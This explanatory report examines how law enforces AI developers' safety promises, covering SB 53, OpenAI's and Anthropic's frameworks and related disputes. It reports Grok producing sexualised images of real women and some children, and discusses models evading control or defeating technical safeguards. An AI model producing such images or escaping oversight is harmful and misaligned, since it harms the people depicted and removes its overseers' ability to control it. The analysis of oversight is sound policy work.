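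Investors have similar protections under securities law, which the CloudEx complaint against Google invoked. All these laws give companies a reason to be honest, but also a reason to publish less. A developer that describes its precautions in detail and reports its failures gives investigators two sets of statements to compare. Subpoenas partly offset this incentive because they can obtain records that a more secretive company would never have published.

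### Grok's sexualised images

Regulators can sometimes act against a company without showing that it broke a promise. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the AI model made by X's owner xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied, and some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

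xAI's usage policy already forbade users to depict real people in a pornographic manner or to sexualise children. But the policy bound the users, while xAI ran the model that made the pictures. It could have blocked such requests from the start, as other developers tried to do. The wording was also narrow, because a picture of a woman in a bikini may humiliate her without being pornographic.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse rather than stopping it. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation. The same day, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers.

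xAI's written policy had been in force throughout, so it cannot explain the change. Public anger and the threat of bans or fines probably do. The change was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in the following weeks, it still often produced sexualised images of people who, they told it, had not consented. The European Union later banned AI apps made for this purpose, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Such a law applies whatever a company has or has not promised.

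### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, makes developers' published promises about the most severe risks enforceable. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

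The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

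| Duty of a large developer | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework on ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and internal use | Where to set the thresholds and which safeguards to use |
| Follow the framework | How demanding to make it |
| Publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification | Whether to loosen it, since nobody has to approve the change |
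| Summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model | Which assessments its framework calls for |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance | Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Whether the event meets the legal definition, at least at first |

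Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The law also protects staff who work on these risks if they report violations. This protection could matter a great deal because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company ran a test or applied a safeguard internally.

Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also removed a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and the state now receives confidential summaries of them instead.

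The law also leaves a large gap for government work. It does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A Pentagon contract could therefore override part of a framework that California would otherwise enforce.

SB 53's maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that meets the $500 million threshold. One such fine would matter little to a developer that expected to earn $300 million from releasing a model a month early, although several violations and the bad publicity might cost it more. In the simple model from the first section, SB 53 makes breaking a rule more expensive but does little to discourage rewriting one. The company must publish a justification for the change, but it can make the change first.

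New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading developers have signed the Act's code of practice, which requires a safety framework.

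*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that American states' more ambitious bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. That resemblance helped SB 53 pass, but it also means that the law mostly holds companies to standards they had already chosen. Congress could still override the law.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

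OpenAI has had a published safety framework since 2023. Under the April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

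| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
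| Highest level of capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Requires safeguards at some thresholds | Covers them "in some cases" |
| Outside experts | Works with them if it decides a release warrants it | "May" ask for their input |
| Oversight of the document | A group of OpenAI's safety leaders | The legal department, with other staff, manages updates |

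Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". That fairly describes what OpenAI promises to do, but the newer document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. The law probably explains both differences. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Manipulation reappeared in the document written partly for European regulators, but OpenAI called its approach to that risk exploratory and set no levels for it. It would therefore be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

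OpenAI's omission is clearest in how the new framework treats cyberattacks. The framework's top level, Tier 3, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI copied this description almost word for word from the Critical threshold in the older framework but left out the instruction to halt further development.

That instruction soon became relevant. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation and adopted new monitoring that used about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September,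 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI released the model that month.

OpenAI can argue that it obeyed its rule because it specified safeguards before going ahead. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had intended to write these standards into the framework before any model became Critical, but instead improvised them under pressure. Both accounts are plausible, since that passage of the framework required OpenAI to specify the safeguards but not to put them in the framework itself. The pause and the extra computing cost are some evidence that the rule constrained OpenAI, but the Hugging Face incident only weeks earlier might have led to the same measures without any rule.

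### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" of such models.

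OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy.

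The text partly supports each side. The list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. But in the neighbouring description of the risk, OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to defeat its technical controls could undermine its other precautions. OpenAI could reasonably say it wrote the requirement for that danger. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode nevertheless thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release.

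OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but was applying the safeguards because it could not rule that capability out. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but concluded from imperfect tests that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard after the Hugging Face incident.

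In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The new accusations concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out tiers for assessing risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and pointed to its published safety reports, which assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework.

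For cyberattacks this is a reasonable answer, because a Critical rating in the Preparedness Framework has almost the same definition as Tier 3 in OpenAI's newer framework. It works less well for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. OpenAI wrote in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk. If it made those estimates for these models, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. Otherwise, it may have failed to follow its own framework.

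OpenAI still has some possible defenses. It promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It might also argue that its assessment of AI self-improvement covers the most important part of the loss-of-control risk. The good-faith exemption may protect its statements about its compliance but does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

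The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No action under SB 53 appears to have become public since. California's November complaint does not list SB 53 among the statutes on its title page. The state may have found broader laws a better fit because the Hugging Face incident happened during testing, while OpenAI's compliance framework mainly covers models it has released.

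Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it when necessary. The allegations also show that even a rule a company writes for itself can be hard to enforce. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI meant, and OpenAI's wording gives it several ways to avoid the rule.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

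Anthropic changed its best-known safety promise in February 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company had promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep the risks under control. The pledge applied even if competitors did not pause. Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar rules and that governments would eventually make them compulsory.

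The new version replaced that pledge with a promise to consider delaying development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to be more open about risks by publishing regular reports, and to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself against them. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

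Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors continued. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also wrote that tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet some of the strictest security standards alone.

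Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company presented the pledge as a way to make rivals more careful. Critics also doubt that the new condition would ever apply. Two companies equally close to building a dangerous model would both continue if each will stop only when it is clearly ahead.

Chris Painter of METR saw an early draft and praised its emphasis on transparency. But he told TIME that without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web.

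Deception law does little to prevent a change like this, because a company that announces it is dropping a promise before breaking it has told the public the truth about what it will do. Customers or investors who relied on the old promise might have a complaint, but they would need to show that the company misled them when it made the promise. The law punishes developers much more readily for secretly ignoring a pause pledge than for openly deleting it.

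### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

OpenAI's compliance framework is the best evidence that legal liability leads companies to make weaker promises. OpenAI already had a document with an instruction to halt development, but when it needed a legally enforceable framework, it wrote another without that instruction. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also separated its legal and voluntary commitments by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

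However, companies were weakening their promises before they faced these penalties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. OpenAI's April 2025 revision came months before SB 53. Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pause commitment were mainly competition and the difficulty of acting alone. Its separate compliance document had probably kept the pledge outside SB 53's main duty anyway, so commercial pressure explains that change better than the law does.

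Companies also continue to announce measures that the law does not require. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it. The same month, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These commitments are more concrete than OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outsiders. OpenAI made them after a serious incident, while regulators were investigating, so legal pressure may have encouraged them.

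A company may not fully protect itself by putting its cautious promises in one document and its ambitious ones in another. SB 53 defines a safety framework by its function, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. OpenAI has also written that the two documents "together describe" its practices. A prosecutor could argue that the duty to comply covers both. OpenAI would reply that it clearly named the newer document as its California framework. Even if OpenAI won that argument, a materially misleading statement in the older Preparedness Framework could break the law.

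If courts took the broader view, developers would have a reason to weaken their voluntary documents too, or to word them as hopes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) already tends toward such wording. It says safety documentation "should be required" before a major training run continues. But it calls full safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to proceed) an "aspirational north star" and its own list of practices "initial guidelines", which would give a prosecutor little to enforce.
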